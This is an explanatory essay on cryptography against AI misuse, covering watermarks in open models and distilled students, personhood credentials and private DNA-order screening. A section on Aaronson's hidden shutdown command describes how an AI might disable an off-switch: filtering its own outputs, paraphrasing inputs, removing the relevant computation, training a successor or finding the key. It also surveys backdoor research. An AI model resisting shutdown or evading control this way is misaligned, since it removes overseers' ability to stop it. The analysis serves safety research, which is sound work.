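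Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, compared the scheme with their own design on two newer models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They object that the older mark always favours the same tokens, which lets outsiders work out the list from the model's outputs. OpenStamp changes the last layer so that the context selects a mixture of several secret lists, and sentences with similar meanings get similar mixtures. Its detector compares a text's probability under the marked model with its probability under the unmarked original, which the developer must keep private. The table shows the share of marked texts that each detector recognised on Llama-2-7B at a false positive rate of 1%.

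| Change | Christ and colleagues | OpenStamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 99.3% | 100% |
| Another model paraphrases the text | 72.4% | 90.7% |
| Fine-tuning on instructions, then news text | 96.5% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on instructions, then answers to instructions | 70.7% | 69.9% |

These figures make the older scheme look somewhat better than it is, because it needs a stronger mark to reach them. When both marks disturb the text about equally, the older scheme detects around 87% and OpenStamp more than 99%.

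Fine-tuning a model on general web text damages its watermark far more than rounding or removing weights does. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that the watermarks of that time mostly survived rounding and the removal of unimportant weights, but that a few steps of fine-tuning could erase them. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, repeated the test on OpenStamp with 64-token texts. When the weights were rounded to 8 bits or 30% of them were removed, the detector recognised 85.6% to 94.8% of watermarked texts. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, it recognised 28.8% on one model and 11.6% on the other.

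Shekhar and colleagues also derived a formula that explains the difference. For small changes, the average evidence per token changes by the covariance between how much the mark raises each token's score and how much the modification raises it. The covariance is close to zero for random noise. Fine-tuning tends to lower the scores that the mark raised, so the covariance is negative and the evidence disappears. In their measurements, the formula predicted the direction and rough size of the loss.

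Some designs last longer. *OpenMarkX* trains its mark to resist such changes, and its detector still recognised 70% of marked texts after 300 steps and 37% after 1,500, at a more lenient false positive rate of 5%. All these tests used small models. People often fine-tune downloaded models for legitimate reasons, so many marks will disappear without anyone trying to remove them. A mark in the weights is therefore useful mainly for tracing text from people who run a model without modifying it.

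### How a student model inherits a mark

Someone who wants a company's model but cannot get its weights can train another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and the stronger model is called the teacher and the new one the student. The student runs on its owner's computers and sampling software, but it may still carry a trace of the teacher's watermark.

The trace arises because Aaronson's scheme always favours the same next tokens after the same context. This repetition is otherwise a drawback of the scheme, but a student that is trained on thousands of marked answers meets the same preferences repeatedly and learns them. A watermark that draws fresh randomness for every answer, as the undetectable schemes do, gives the student no such stable pattern to learn.

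Sander and colleagues tested this with TextSeal, Meta's two-key version of Aaronson's scheme. A teacher model with 14 billion parameters generated solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems, once with each of three watermarks (Aaronson's, TextSeal and SynthID-Text) and once with none. They discarded wrong or repetitive solutions and problems that the student model could already solve, which left about 2,000 to 2,400 solutions per method. They then trained a student with 3 billion parameters on each set. The watermarks did not prevent the distillation. The student's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, rose from 64.5% to 75.5% after training on unmarked solutions, and to between 75.2% and 79.9% after training on marked ones.

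To look for the trace, the researchers fed the training solutions back into the student and recorded the token it ranked most likely at each position. They then scored these predictions with the secret key, as they would score a text. A student can also predict favoured tokens by copying them from earlier in the same solution, so they scored each context only once per solution. They also removed duplicates across solutions, which left between 1.4 and 2.2 million predictions per method.

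All three watermarks had passed to the student. For TextSeal, the probability of such a high score by chance was 2.1 × 10^(−84), or 3.7 × 10^(−110) when the test gave more weight to positions where the model had more choice. The trace is very faint, and the probabilities are this small because the test covered so many predictions. The first figure corresponds to a lead of between 0.01 and 0.02 per token, compared with 1.08 in directly marked text with four equally likely options at every step. With a lead that small, a detector would need tens of thousands of tokens to reach three standard deviations.

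The test requires the key, marked text of the kind the student trained on, and access to the student's predictions at every position. Anyone can get these predictions from a model with downloadable weights, but few companies offer them for a closed model. *Watermark Basins* (2026) develops a test that doesn't need the weights. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) shows that a student can inherit a mark from the teacher's scores for the student's own answers, without training on any of the teacher's writing. That mark was still detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more than the further training did.

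### What an inherited mark could prove

Distillation has become a diplomatic issue. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (*US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, The Next Web, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

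An inherited mark can show that a model has trained on text marked with a particular key, but not how the developer got that text. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes the test result as evidence that the model was exposed to the watermark in training. Anthropic now watermarks the text of its new models, and its customers publish some of that text on the web. A developer who trains on web pages will therefore take in some marked text without using Claude. A company could make the evidence more specific by giving suspicious accounts their own key, since text with that mark would have come from those accounts.

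Even then, the mark wouldn't settle the dispute between the US official and the people close to the Chinese developers, because it doesn't measure how much of the student's ability came from the teacher. In Meta's experiment, the student that learned from unmarked text improved about as much as the others and had no mark.

The new watermarks also come too late for most of the accusations, because student models trained on earlier, unmarked outputs would carry no trace of them. OpenAI's watermark is still off by default in the API, the natural way to collect answers in bulk. A distiller can also have another model paraphrase the answers before training on them, which removes most of the watermark.

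### A shutdown command in the weights

In his 2022 lecture, Aaronson made the more ambitious proposal of hiding an off-switch in a model's weights where the AI could not find it. An AI pursuing a goal has a reason to disable its off-switch, since it can't reach the goal once someone turns it off. The developers would train the AI to shut down, or to let humans take control, when it receives a bizarre input that only they know, such as "ROSEBUD456", the example in his 2025 talk. The idea draws on *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), in which Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues argued that whoever trains certain kinds of model can hide a behaviour in them that nobody else can feasibly find, even with all the weights.

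*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) identifies two problems with that result. The earlier constructions for published weights work only for networks with one hidden layer, whereas language models have dozens. In one of those constructions, someone without the secret can manipulate the model more effectively than someone who has it, a problem the paper credits Christ and Gunn with noticing. The paper's own result covers a class of deeper networks and avoids the second problem. But its secret lets the trainer find different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. This could help prove who trained a copied model, but it does not give anyone a shutdown command.

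Aaronson hoped that people could try the idea on existing language models, and the obvious way is to train a model on examples of the command and the desired reaction. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a secret rule taught only through labelled examples can't have cryptographic protection, because the training that teaches the model the rule is itself a method for learning it from examples. An examiner with as many examples as the developer used can run the same training and obtain a working copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either. In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no rule both worked and resisted recovery. However, the theorem assumes that the examiner has seen the command in use, and developers who keep it for emergencies would give nobody any examples.

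### Hidden is not the same as permanent

Aaronson's more basic objection to his own idea is that an undetectable command may still be removable. An AI trying to avoid shutdown can surround itself with simple software that checks its outputs and replaces anything that looks like a shutdown, without knowing the command or where it is in the weights. Aaronson told Filan that the command should therefore trigger something the AI might do anyway in its normal work, so that blocking it would also block useful behaviour.

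Filan pointed out that the command must also look ordinary, or a filter could block it by discarding every strange input. He suggested using a watermark as the command. The AI would shut down when it read a text that scored high under a secret key, and nobody without the key could tell such a text from any other. Aaronson replied that the AI might find and remove the part of its own network that computes the pseudorandom function. Preventing that would require hiding the computation inside the weights, which he did not know how to do even for ordinary watermarks.

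It is sometimes possible to disable a hidden behaviour without looking for it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved this for certain tasks in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), using ideas related to a classic trick. Suppose the correct answers obey the rule f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r). To get the answer for x, the user picks a random r, queries the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The model never receives x itself, so a secret command in x has no effect. Most questions in ordinary language have no such formula, but paraphrasing every input before it reaches the model would work in a similar way, and would probably remove a secret command such as "ROSEBUD456".

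The AI could also train a successor. Aaronson sees one obstacle, which is that the AI would face its own alignment problem in making the successor share its goals. Training by distillation can take fairly little data. Meta's student model gained more than ten percentage points from about 2,000 solutions. A watermark can pass to such a student because it affects nearly every answer the teacher gives. A shutdown command affects none of the teacher's ordinary answers, so a student trained on them probably won't acquire it.

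Finally, people have to keep the key secret for as long as the AI runs, including from the AI itself, and still be able to get it quickly in an emergency. Aaronson joked about a story in which the machines torture humans to find the key. A more ordinary danger is that someone stores the key on a computer that an AI can search.

In his 2025 talk, Aaronson left open how to define a shutdown command that a model can't remove without losing abilities it is unwilling to lose. The game that Christ and colleagues use for watermarks in weights is a possible starting point. The adversary receives the marked weights and wins by returning unmarked ones whose loss of quality is below a fixed limit. But they measure that loss by how far the biases have moved, and wrapping a model in other software doesn't move them. A definition for shutdown commands would have to cover the whole system, including any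 wrapper or successor, and account for what it can still do and the resources needed to build it. It would also need a way to measure the abilities that an AI would be unwilling to lose, and nobody has proposed one.

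## One operator posing as many people: anonymous credentials

Watermarks do little to stop someone who runs thousands of AI accounts that pass as separate people. The operator can use an open model that doesn't watermark its output, and the accounts may not need to write anything. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes accounts that only repost what real people have written, with an AI picking the posts that suit a political agenda. Such accounts mislead others about how many people are taking part. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked the public about net neutrality in 2017, bots sent in nearly 18 million comments.

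Websites used to keep bots out with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. According to Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026), bots now solve them faster and more reliably than humans. Some sites ask for a selfie with a driving licence instead, but AI can fake the photo, and an honest user who sends a real one gives up their anonymity.

Adler and colleagues propose that an issuer, such as a government, give each person at most one "personhood credential" after a check that involves some offline step, such as getting a passport. The holder can then prove to a website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one. The site can limit each person to one account, and keep out someone it has banned, without learning who they are. The design has to withstand an operator who wants more accounts than the limit allows, and also a coalition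 of websites and the issuer that pool their records to find out what one person does across the web.

### Blind signatures

If the issuer gave each person a signed number, it could recognise that number if a website later shared it with the issuer. In 1985 the cryptographer David Chaum described credentials that prevent this. They can be built with blind signatures, which let a signer sign a message without seeing it.

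A toy RSA scheme with modulus 33, public exponent 3 and private exponent 7 shows how this works. Each result is reduced to its remainder after division by 33. Ana wants a signature on the message 2. She picks a random blinding number, 5, and cubes it to get 125, which reduces to 26. She multiplies this by her message to get 52, which reduces to 19, and sends 19 to the issuer. The issuer signs it by computing 19^7, which reduces to 13. This signature contains an extra factor of 5, because raising a number to the power 3 and then to the power 7 gives back the same number. Ana removes the factor by multiplying by 20, which undoes multiplication by 5 because 5 × 20 = 100 reduces to 1. She gets 13 × 20 = 260, which reduces to 29, the correct signature on 2.

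The issuer would have received the same 19 if the message had been 4 and the blinding number 7. The 19 therefore doesn't help the issuer work out which message it signed, however much computing power it has. Someone who breaks RSA could forge new signatures but still couldn't trace old ones.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how Privacy Pass, an internet standard, uses blind signatures to limit traffic. A user's device collects a batch of tokens, which are blindly signed random numbers, say 100 an hour, and uses one for each request. The website checks the signature and that nobody has used the token before. This works for limiting requests but works poorly for accounts. If Ana shows the same token to two websites, they can link her visits, and if she has 100 tokens, she can open 100 accounts on one site.

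### Proving without showing

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Ana wants to prove to a website that she knows a number x for which 2^x leaves a remainder of 14 when divided by 101. Her number is 10. She picks a random number r from 0 to 99, say 7, and sends the website the remainder when 2^7 is divided by 101, which is 27. The website then tosses a coin.

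- On heads, it asks for r and checks that 2^r leaves 27.
- On tails, it asks for r + x, which is 17, and checks that 2^17 leaves the same remainder as 27 × 14. Both leave 75.

If the sum is 100 or more, Ana subtracts 100, so either answer alone is a random number from 0 to 99 and reveals nothing about x. But anyone who could answer both questions could subtract one answer from the other and get x. A cheat who doesn't know x can therefore prepare for only one question in each round, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

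Cryptographers can build such proofs for practically any statement that a computer can check. Adler and colleagues sketch a version in which the issuer keeps a list of public keys and lets each person who enrols add exactly one. Ana proves to the website that she holds the secret key matching one of the public keys on the list. The website doesn't learn which one, and neither does the issuer, even if the website passes the proof on.

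### One pseudonym per site

This proof alone hides Ana too well, because she could come back a thousand times and look like a thousand people. Her phone therefore also computes a pseudonym, which cryptographers call a nullifier. It is the output of a pseudorandom function whose key is Ana's secret and whose input is the website's name. The zero-knowledge proof covers this step too, so Ana can't just make up a number. Suppose Ana and Ben both join a forum and a ticket shop:

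| | Forum | Ticket shop |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4821 | 9067 |
| Ben | 1350 | 7714 |

If Ana tries to open a second forum account, her phone can only produce 4821 again, and the forum refuses. If the forum bans her, it puts 4821 on a blocklist. Suppose the forum, which has 4821 and 1350, compares records with the shop, which has 9067 and 7714. They can't tell from the numbers whether 4821 belongs to the same person as 9067 or 7714. If they could do better than guess, they could also tell the PRF from a truly random function.

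Ana gets only one pseudonym per site because a function has one output for each input, which would be true even of a bad PRF. The PRF's output needs to look random only to protect her privacy.

The input determines how many pseudonyms each person can have. A site can allow three accounts per person by adding a number from 1 to 3 to its name. If it adds the date, everyone gets a new pseudonym each day, which suits a daily quota but makes every ban expire at midnight. Sites that share a name can tell which users they have in common.

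Police who seize Ana's phone and extract her secret can compute her pseudonym on every website and find all her accounts. To prevent this, World ID, the largest system of this kind, keeps part of the PRF key on outside servers. The phone gets Ana's pseudonym through an oblivious PRF, a protocol in which the servers help compute the function's output without learning its input. TACEO, which supplies the service, splits the servers' part of the key among several operators so that none holds all of it. Someone who has only Ana's secret can't reconstruct her past pseudonyms.

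### What the proofs assume

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) formally defines proof-of-personhood systems and gives constructions that meet the definitions. Their guarantees include unlinkability across contexts and resistance to Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many. The proofs assume that trusted authorities have already verified that each credential holder is unique.

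A dishonest issuer can add 10,000 invented people to its list, and the zero-knowledge proofs will hide the fakes as well as they hide everyone else. A government that runs propaganda campaigns abroad could do this for its own accounts. Foreign websites could respond only by rejecting all of that government's credentials, including those held by honest citizens.

Even an honest issuer may give one person two credentials. Some people have duplicate identity documents, and if an issuer relies on people vouching for each other, someone with two separate circles of friends can enrol twice. World scans irises with a device called the Orb, which determined attackers may be able to fool, according to World's own white paper.

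The best evidence on renting accounts comes from Idena, a blockchain that promised one vote and one reward per person. Every one to three weeks, all members had to solve six picture puzzles in the same two minutes, so that hardly anyone could keep up more than one account. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that this kept bots out from 2019 to 2022. Idena also locked up a fifth of each member's earnings. A seller could withdraw that money right after a sale, which would destroy the account, so few people risked buying one.

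Organisers paid people to keep passing Idena's test and hand over their keys. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. Rewards as low as $2 to $14 for half an hour's work attracted people. Nikulin founded Idena and Berman holds its tokens, so neither had an obvious reason to exaggerate the failure.

Idena paid people to hold accounts, which an ordinary website wouldn't do, so renting may be rarer elsewhere. Adler and colleagues add that if a site allows one account per credential, anyone who lends theirs out can't have their own account there. That won't deter people who never use the site. At Idena's prices, an operator could rent 10,000 credentials for $20,000 to $140,000. Few spammers could profit at that price, but a state could easily afford it. Personhood credentials are therefore best understood as a way to raise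 the price of each extra account, which is almost nothing today.

### Lending a credential to an AI agent

Handing a credential to an AI can also be legitimate. Many people now let agents shop or book for them, and a marketplace may want to know whether a real person stands behind each one. Adler and colleagues suggest that the agent should present a proof made with its user's credential. If the agent cheats, the marketplace bans the pseudonym, and the user can't send another agent. The credential then shows that a person will bear the consequences, but it no longer shows that a human is typing. It therefore doesn't help a dating site that wants human conversation, because a member can sign up in person and let an AI write the messages.

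In March 2026, World released AgentKit, a tool for agents acting on behalf of verified people (Biometric Update, *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof of humanity*). In October, it added checks on agents to a set of tools for banks (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, has a narrower aim. It wants AI companies to vouch for each of their users with an anonymous credential that runs out. Thousands of agents may reach a website from one company's servers, and if one of them attacks, the site's easiest defence is to block them all. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies one candidate, which lets the holder show a credential a fixed number of times without anyone being able to link the showings. Another candidate contains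 a hidden counter that the website can raise or lower according to how the agent behaves. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposed a similar system for web agents in July, but these proposals are still drafts.

### What people use today

By the company's count, about 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026). The total was 6 million in July 2024. Larger numbers in the press usually include people who have the app but have never had their eyes scanned. Tinder is bringing World's check to the United States after a pilot in Japan, and Zoom and DocuSign have also added it. Still, 17.9 million is about 0.2% of humanity, so a website that required World ID would turn away almost everyone.

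Tokens that only limit traffic are far more common. Cloudflare has used Privacy Pass since 2019 and handles billions of tokens a day, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of a Cloudflare post. Apple uses the protocol to give people access to its private cloud without linking their requests to their identity, and the search engine Kagi uses it for private search.

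Governments could reach more people than World by building on the documents they already issue. This used to be difficult because passports and digital licences carry ordinary signatures, which weren't designed for zero-knowledge proofs. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) describes work at Google and Microsoft that turns credentials with such signatures into anonymous ones, and calls the approach practical. In September 2026 World released an open-source toolkit for making zero-knowledge proofs on phones, aimed at age checks and digital identity (McConvey, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*, 2026). An age check doesn't help against fake crowds unless it comes with a pseudonym, because one adult could pass it 10,000 times.

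Adler and colleagues based their proposal on the assumption that AI could not pass as a person offline or break advanced cryptography, as was the case in 2024. The assumption about cryptography has looked less safe since Anthropic and OpenAI announced their findings in December 2026. World ID's code documentation (*world_id_primitives* on docs.rs) lists signatures based on an elliptic curve. If the reported flaws concern elliptic curves, World may have to replace those signatures.

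### Exclusion, coercion and the power of issuers

Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to the World Bank's *ID4D Global Dataset*. If websites require credentials based on such documents, these people lose access, and refugees may lose it when they cross a border. Adler and colleagues reply that sites should require credentials only for extra features and should accept several kinds, including biometric ones, since nearly everyone has fingerprints. They also argue that going without credentials is worse, because sites may demand full identification from everybody if fake people overwhelm the web.

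Critics also worry that a hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents, whose posts would then look like the work of bots. Adler and colleagues concede this, and also that people may stop speaking freely if they merely believe that someone can trace them. That fear has some basis, because the theorem covers only the credential, and a website can still recognise visitors by their browser or internet address. Bans also become harsher, because a user banned by mistake can't quietly start again.

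The power of issuers is the hardest of these problems. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, whose models make fake people easier to create, and he co-founded the company behind World, which sells proof that someone is a real person. Two of the proposal's lead authors, Adler and Hitzig, worked at OpenAI. Their paper discloses the connection and endorses no particular system. World has faced legal blocks in several countries and trouble in Chile for collecting minors' biometrics, according to Biometric Update's *World Network reaches 10 million verified humans amid continued legal blocks*. Mozilla similarly objects that if websites came to depend on Apple's tokens, which certify a device, people would need expensive hardware from a few manufacturers to use the web.

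Adler and colleagues propose having many issuers, each with a limit of one credential per person. Nobody then depends on a single issuer, and a wrongly banned user gets a few more chances. However, this also loosens the limit on accounts. If a forum accepts three issuers, one person can open three accounts, and an operator who wants 10,000 accounts needs the help of about 3,300 people instead of 10,000.

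PACT, a design that Mozilla began sketching with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others in May 2026, would let any website vouch for its users based on something that is costly to get in bulk, such as a paid subscription or a verified phone number. It would not try to certify that they are human. A zero-knowledge proof would hide which website had vouched for a user, because that alone reveals something about the person. But the site being visited then couldn't give more access to people vouched for by more reliable sites, so it would have to start every newcomer with the level of access that the least reliable vouching site justifies. It would also struggle to notice if a vouching site was selling endorsements to bot operators. Mozilla hopes to catch such sites by having browsers submit encrypted reports that reveal only each vouching site's overall record of abuse.

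## Orders for dangerous DNA: screening against a secret list

World ID's oblivious PRF hides a user's pseudonyms from the servers that help compute them. DNA companies can use the same kind of protocol to check orders for dangerous sequences.

Screening DNA orders addresses the worry that AI will help someone make a pathogen. No program can test exactly whether a chatbot's answer about virology is harmful, but someone who wants to build a virus from its genome also needs the DNA, and usually has to order it from a company. The order is a string of the letters A, C, G and T, which stand for the four bases of DNA, so a computer can compare it with a list of dangerous sequences.

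Almost every route to an engineered pandemic pathogen relies on synthetic DNA or RNA, according to *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, a June 2026 strategy from the US think tank IFP. But Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch, so screening is only one safeguard among several (reported in 王 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

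### Two secrets that conflict

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free screening system that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022. Its designers include Vaikuntanathan and two of the inventors of RSA, Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir.

A DNA company could send each order to a central service that keeps an up-to-date list of hazards. Customers may object, because an order can contain a trade secret such as an unpublished drug design. The service could instead send its list to every company, but then the list would probably leak. Attackers would learn about newly discovered hazards and which altered versions of known hazards the service looks for.

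People disagree about how much it matters to keep the list secret. In 2024 every hazard on SecureDNA's list was already public. The SecureDNA team told Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, that secrecy is not very important, except for the few hazards that are not yet widely known. Sherman and colleagues still consider secrecy an important goal, and note that a much simpler design would suffice if the list did not have to be secret.

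### Cutting up the order

SecureDNA's software cuts an order into overlapping windows. With windows of four bases, ATGCCA would become ATGC, TGCC and GCCA. The real windows are 30 or 42 bases long, so a 1,000-base order has 971 windows of 30 bases. Different DNA can code for the same protein, so the software also translates the order into amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and checks windows of 20 amino acids.

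The system can only find exact matches because it compares hashes of the windows, and the hashes of two windows that differ in one base look unrelated. The list's maintainers therefore have to add altered versions in advance. A window of 42 bases has 126 versions with one changed base. For some proteins, the software also predicts which changes would leave the protein working. To avoid false alarms, the maintainers then remove windows that also occur in harmless sequences.

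Hashing alone would not protect either secret, because there are only 4^30, or about 10^18, possible windows of 30 bases. A thousand computers, each hashing a billion windows a second, could hash them all in two weeks and then look up any value they were given. A secret key keeps outsiders from doing this. But if the company and the database both hold the key, each can still test guesses about the other's data.

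### The oblivious PRF

SecureDNA gives the key to a third party, the key server, which helps to compute each value without learning the window. The function is

F_k(x) = H(x)^k,

where x is the window, k is the key and H is a public hash function. The values of H belong to a group, which here means a set of numbers that can be multiplied and raised to powers without leaving the set. The DNA company's computer, called the client, picks a random number r for each window. Then:

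1. The client sends H(x)^r to the key server.
2. The key server raises this to the power k and returns H(x)^(rk).
3. The client takes the r-th root and obtains H(x)^k.

Suppose we keep only remainders after division by 23, and H(x) = 8, r = 4 and k = 5. The client computes 8^4 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 2, and sends the 2. The server computes 2^5 = 32 and returns the remainder, 9. The powers of 8 repeat every 11 steps, and 4 × 3 = 12 is one more than 11, so the client can take the fourth root by cubing. It computes 9^3 = 729, which leaves 16. This is correct because 8^5 = 32,768 also leaves 16.

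The server received only the 2. As with a blind signature, that number reveals nothing about the window, however much computing power the server has, because every other possible hash value (except 1, which practically never occurs) also has an r that leads to 2. For the value 16, for example, it is r = 3.

The maintainers put every window on the hazard list through the same function, and a separate database server stores only the results. The client sends its value, 16, to this server, which reports whether it matches a stored result. The server can't recover the window from 16 without the key. The exchange still reveals the length of the order to the server, which can also detect when two customers order the same window, because equal windows give equal values.

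After a check, the database server returns a signed and dated statement of how many windows were screened and against which version of the list. The company can keep this as evidence that it screened the order.

### Splitting the key

Anyone with the whole key could compute F_k for any guess and compare the result with stored values, which would expose both the orders and the list. SecureDNA therefore splits the key among several servers, using a method Shamir published in 1979.

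In the example, exponents count modulo 11, because the powers repeat every 11 steps. To share the key 5, we pick a random line whose value at zero is 5, such as 5 + 4z. Server 1 gets the line's value at 1, which is 9. Server 2 gets the value at 2, which is 13, or 2 modulo 11. Server 3 gets the value at 3, which is 17, or 6 modulo 11. Any two servers could work out the line and therefore the key. One server's value alone gives no information about the key, because for every possible key there is a line through that server's point.

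The servers can answer a query without putting the key together. A line's value at 0 is twice its value at 1 minus its value at 2. Here 2 × 9 − 2 = 16, which reduces to 5, the key. Server 1 therefore raises the client's number to the power 2 × 9, which reduces to 7, and server 2 raises it to the power −2, which reduces to 9. When the client sends 2, server 1 returns the remainder of 2^7, which is 13, and server 2 returns the remainder of 2^9, which is 6. The client multiplies them to get 78, whose remainder is 9, the same answer a single server with the whole key would give.

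With a higher-degree curve, the system can require more servers, for instance any three out of five. The servers also replace their shares regularly, so a thief has to steal enough shares before the next change.

Nobody can then test a guess without the help of enough servers, and the servers limit how many queries they answer. At ten billion base pairs a year, a rate the prototype could handle, trying every possible window of 30 bases would take about 100 million years. Customers can still learn whether their own order matches the list, whatever the limit, because the company has to tell them if it refuses the order.

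### What the proofs cover

In *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues compare the protocol with an imaginary trusted party that takes the client's windows and returns the function's values. The adversary may control clients and fewer than half of the key servers, and it sees everything they see. In the basic version, those clients and servers still follow the protocol. The theorem is that such an adversary can feasibly learn no more than it would from the trusted party.

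The proof treats H as a truly random function and relies on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption (DDH). Under DDH, no feasible computation can distinguish g^(ab) from a random member of the group when given only g, g^a and g^b, where g is a member of the group and a and b are secret random exponents.

A hacked server might return a wrong number. The client would then compute a wrong value, the database would find no match, and a dangerous order would pass. The client can catch this with one extra query. Suppose it already knows that 3 raised to the power of the key leaves 13 when divided by 23. Its window has the hash 8, so it adds a query for 9, because 8 × 9 = 72, which leaves 3. The correct answers are 16 for the window and 8 for the extra query, and their product, 128, leaves 13 as expected.

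The client hides each query with its own random r, so a server that changes one answer can't compute the change to the other that would keep the product right. One extra query is enough for a whole batch, and in every test it added less than 5% to the computation. This fast check needs a new hardness assumption, supported only in an idealised model of groups. A slightly slower version doesn't need the assumption.

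The theorems assume that the client follows the protocol. That is reasonable for a company that wants to avoid making hazards, and a company that doesn't can skip the screening altogether. The theorems also don't rule out a database server that reports every order as harmless. The designers suggest keeping three copies of the database and using the majority answer.

Sherman and colleagues examined the software around the cryptography and found that servers could not confirm a client's identity, so a corrupted server could have used up a company's query allowance to probe the list. They rated the risk as low, and version 1.1.0 of the software fixed the flaw.

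A large quantum computer would break DDH because it could compute discrete logarithms, that is, find k from g and g^k. Clients receive such a pair for the extra check, so anyone with the pair and a quantum computer could recover the key and test guesses against stored values. The numbers clients sent to the key servers would remain safe, since even an adversary with unlimited computing power could learn nothing from them. SecureDNA's documentation suggests an elliptic curve as the group, so the weaknesses announced in December 2026 could make the system vulnerable sooner if they affect such curves. Cryptographers have designed other oblivious PRFs based on lattice problems.

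### Speed and false alarms

Baum and colleagues tested the prototype on more than 150,000 genes and short strands that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made, 67 million base pairs in all. The software would have refused 0.41% of the genes. The researchers checked the matches and found that every refused gene was closely related to the hazard it matched, so none was a random false alarm. The test also included 6 million base pairs of DNA made for storing data, and none of it raised an alarm.

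If the true rate of random false alarms were above 1 in 50,000, a test of this size would probably have found at least one. But the designers judged their own system, and they didn't count refusals of less dangerous relatives of listed viruses as false alarms. A laboratory that studies such a relative might count them. It can ask its biosafety officer for a signed exemption that names the organisms it may work with. Its researchers then submit the exemption with their orders, along with proof of identity from a hardware key or a one-time code.

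Checking a typical order took less time than most web pages take to load. The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run. Baum and colleagues estimated in 2024 that $50,000 of server hardware would be enough to screen all the DNA made in the world for the next five years.

Independent testing began in August 2025. NIST runs the monthly tests with SecureDNA and two other organisations, and DNA companies label 1,000 sequences as "flag" or "no flag". NIST grades 400 of the labels, 200 for dangerous sequences and 200 for harmless ones. A company that catches all 200 dangerous sequences probably misses fewer than 1.5% of sequences like them. The 200 harmless sequences are too few to measure a false alarm rate as low as the one SecureDNA reports. Companies also know they are being tested, so the results don't show how carefully they treat ordinary orders.

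### Companies and machines that don't screen

In 2024, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, voluntarily screened an estimated 80% of the world's synthetic DNA by volume, much of which comes from large companies. An attacker needs only one company that doesn't screen, and Baum and colleagues cite an experiment in which chatbots suggested ordering from companies outside the consortium.

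In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) therefore aim for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic mock attacks. According to the IFP strategy, screening can work with less than full coverage as long as attackers can't tell which companies screen. This protection is much weaker than a theorem would give, because one successful order shows an attacker which company to use.

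A laboratory can also buy a benchtop synthesiser and make DNA itself. These machines appeal to customers who want to keep their designs from everyone, including the DNA company. SecureDNA can screen these designs too, and a $50 computer is fast enough to run the client. But the check works only if the manufacturer builds the machine so that it won't run without approval. The check also needs a secure connection to the servers and has to account for users who tamper with the machine's supplies.

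AI protein-design tools can produce sequences that work like a listed hazard but look different from it, and developers of screening software have updated their tools in response. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four updated tools on fragments of redesigned proteins of concern. Two of them reliably recognised fragments as short as 50 bases, and newer versions of the other two did better than earlier ones. Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop methods that don't depend on comparing sequences.

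AI tools could also add a watermark to the proteins they design. Google DeepMind announced such a method in September 2026 (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026, *SynthID Bio*). NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes it as a proof of concept that marks protein sequences and structures without degrading their function. A DNA company could use the mark to recognise designs from a tool with good safeguards, but it could not treat an unmarked order as suspicious, since natural sequences and designs from other tools carry no mark.

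### The rules in late 2026

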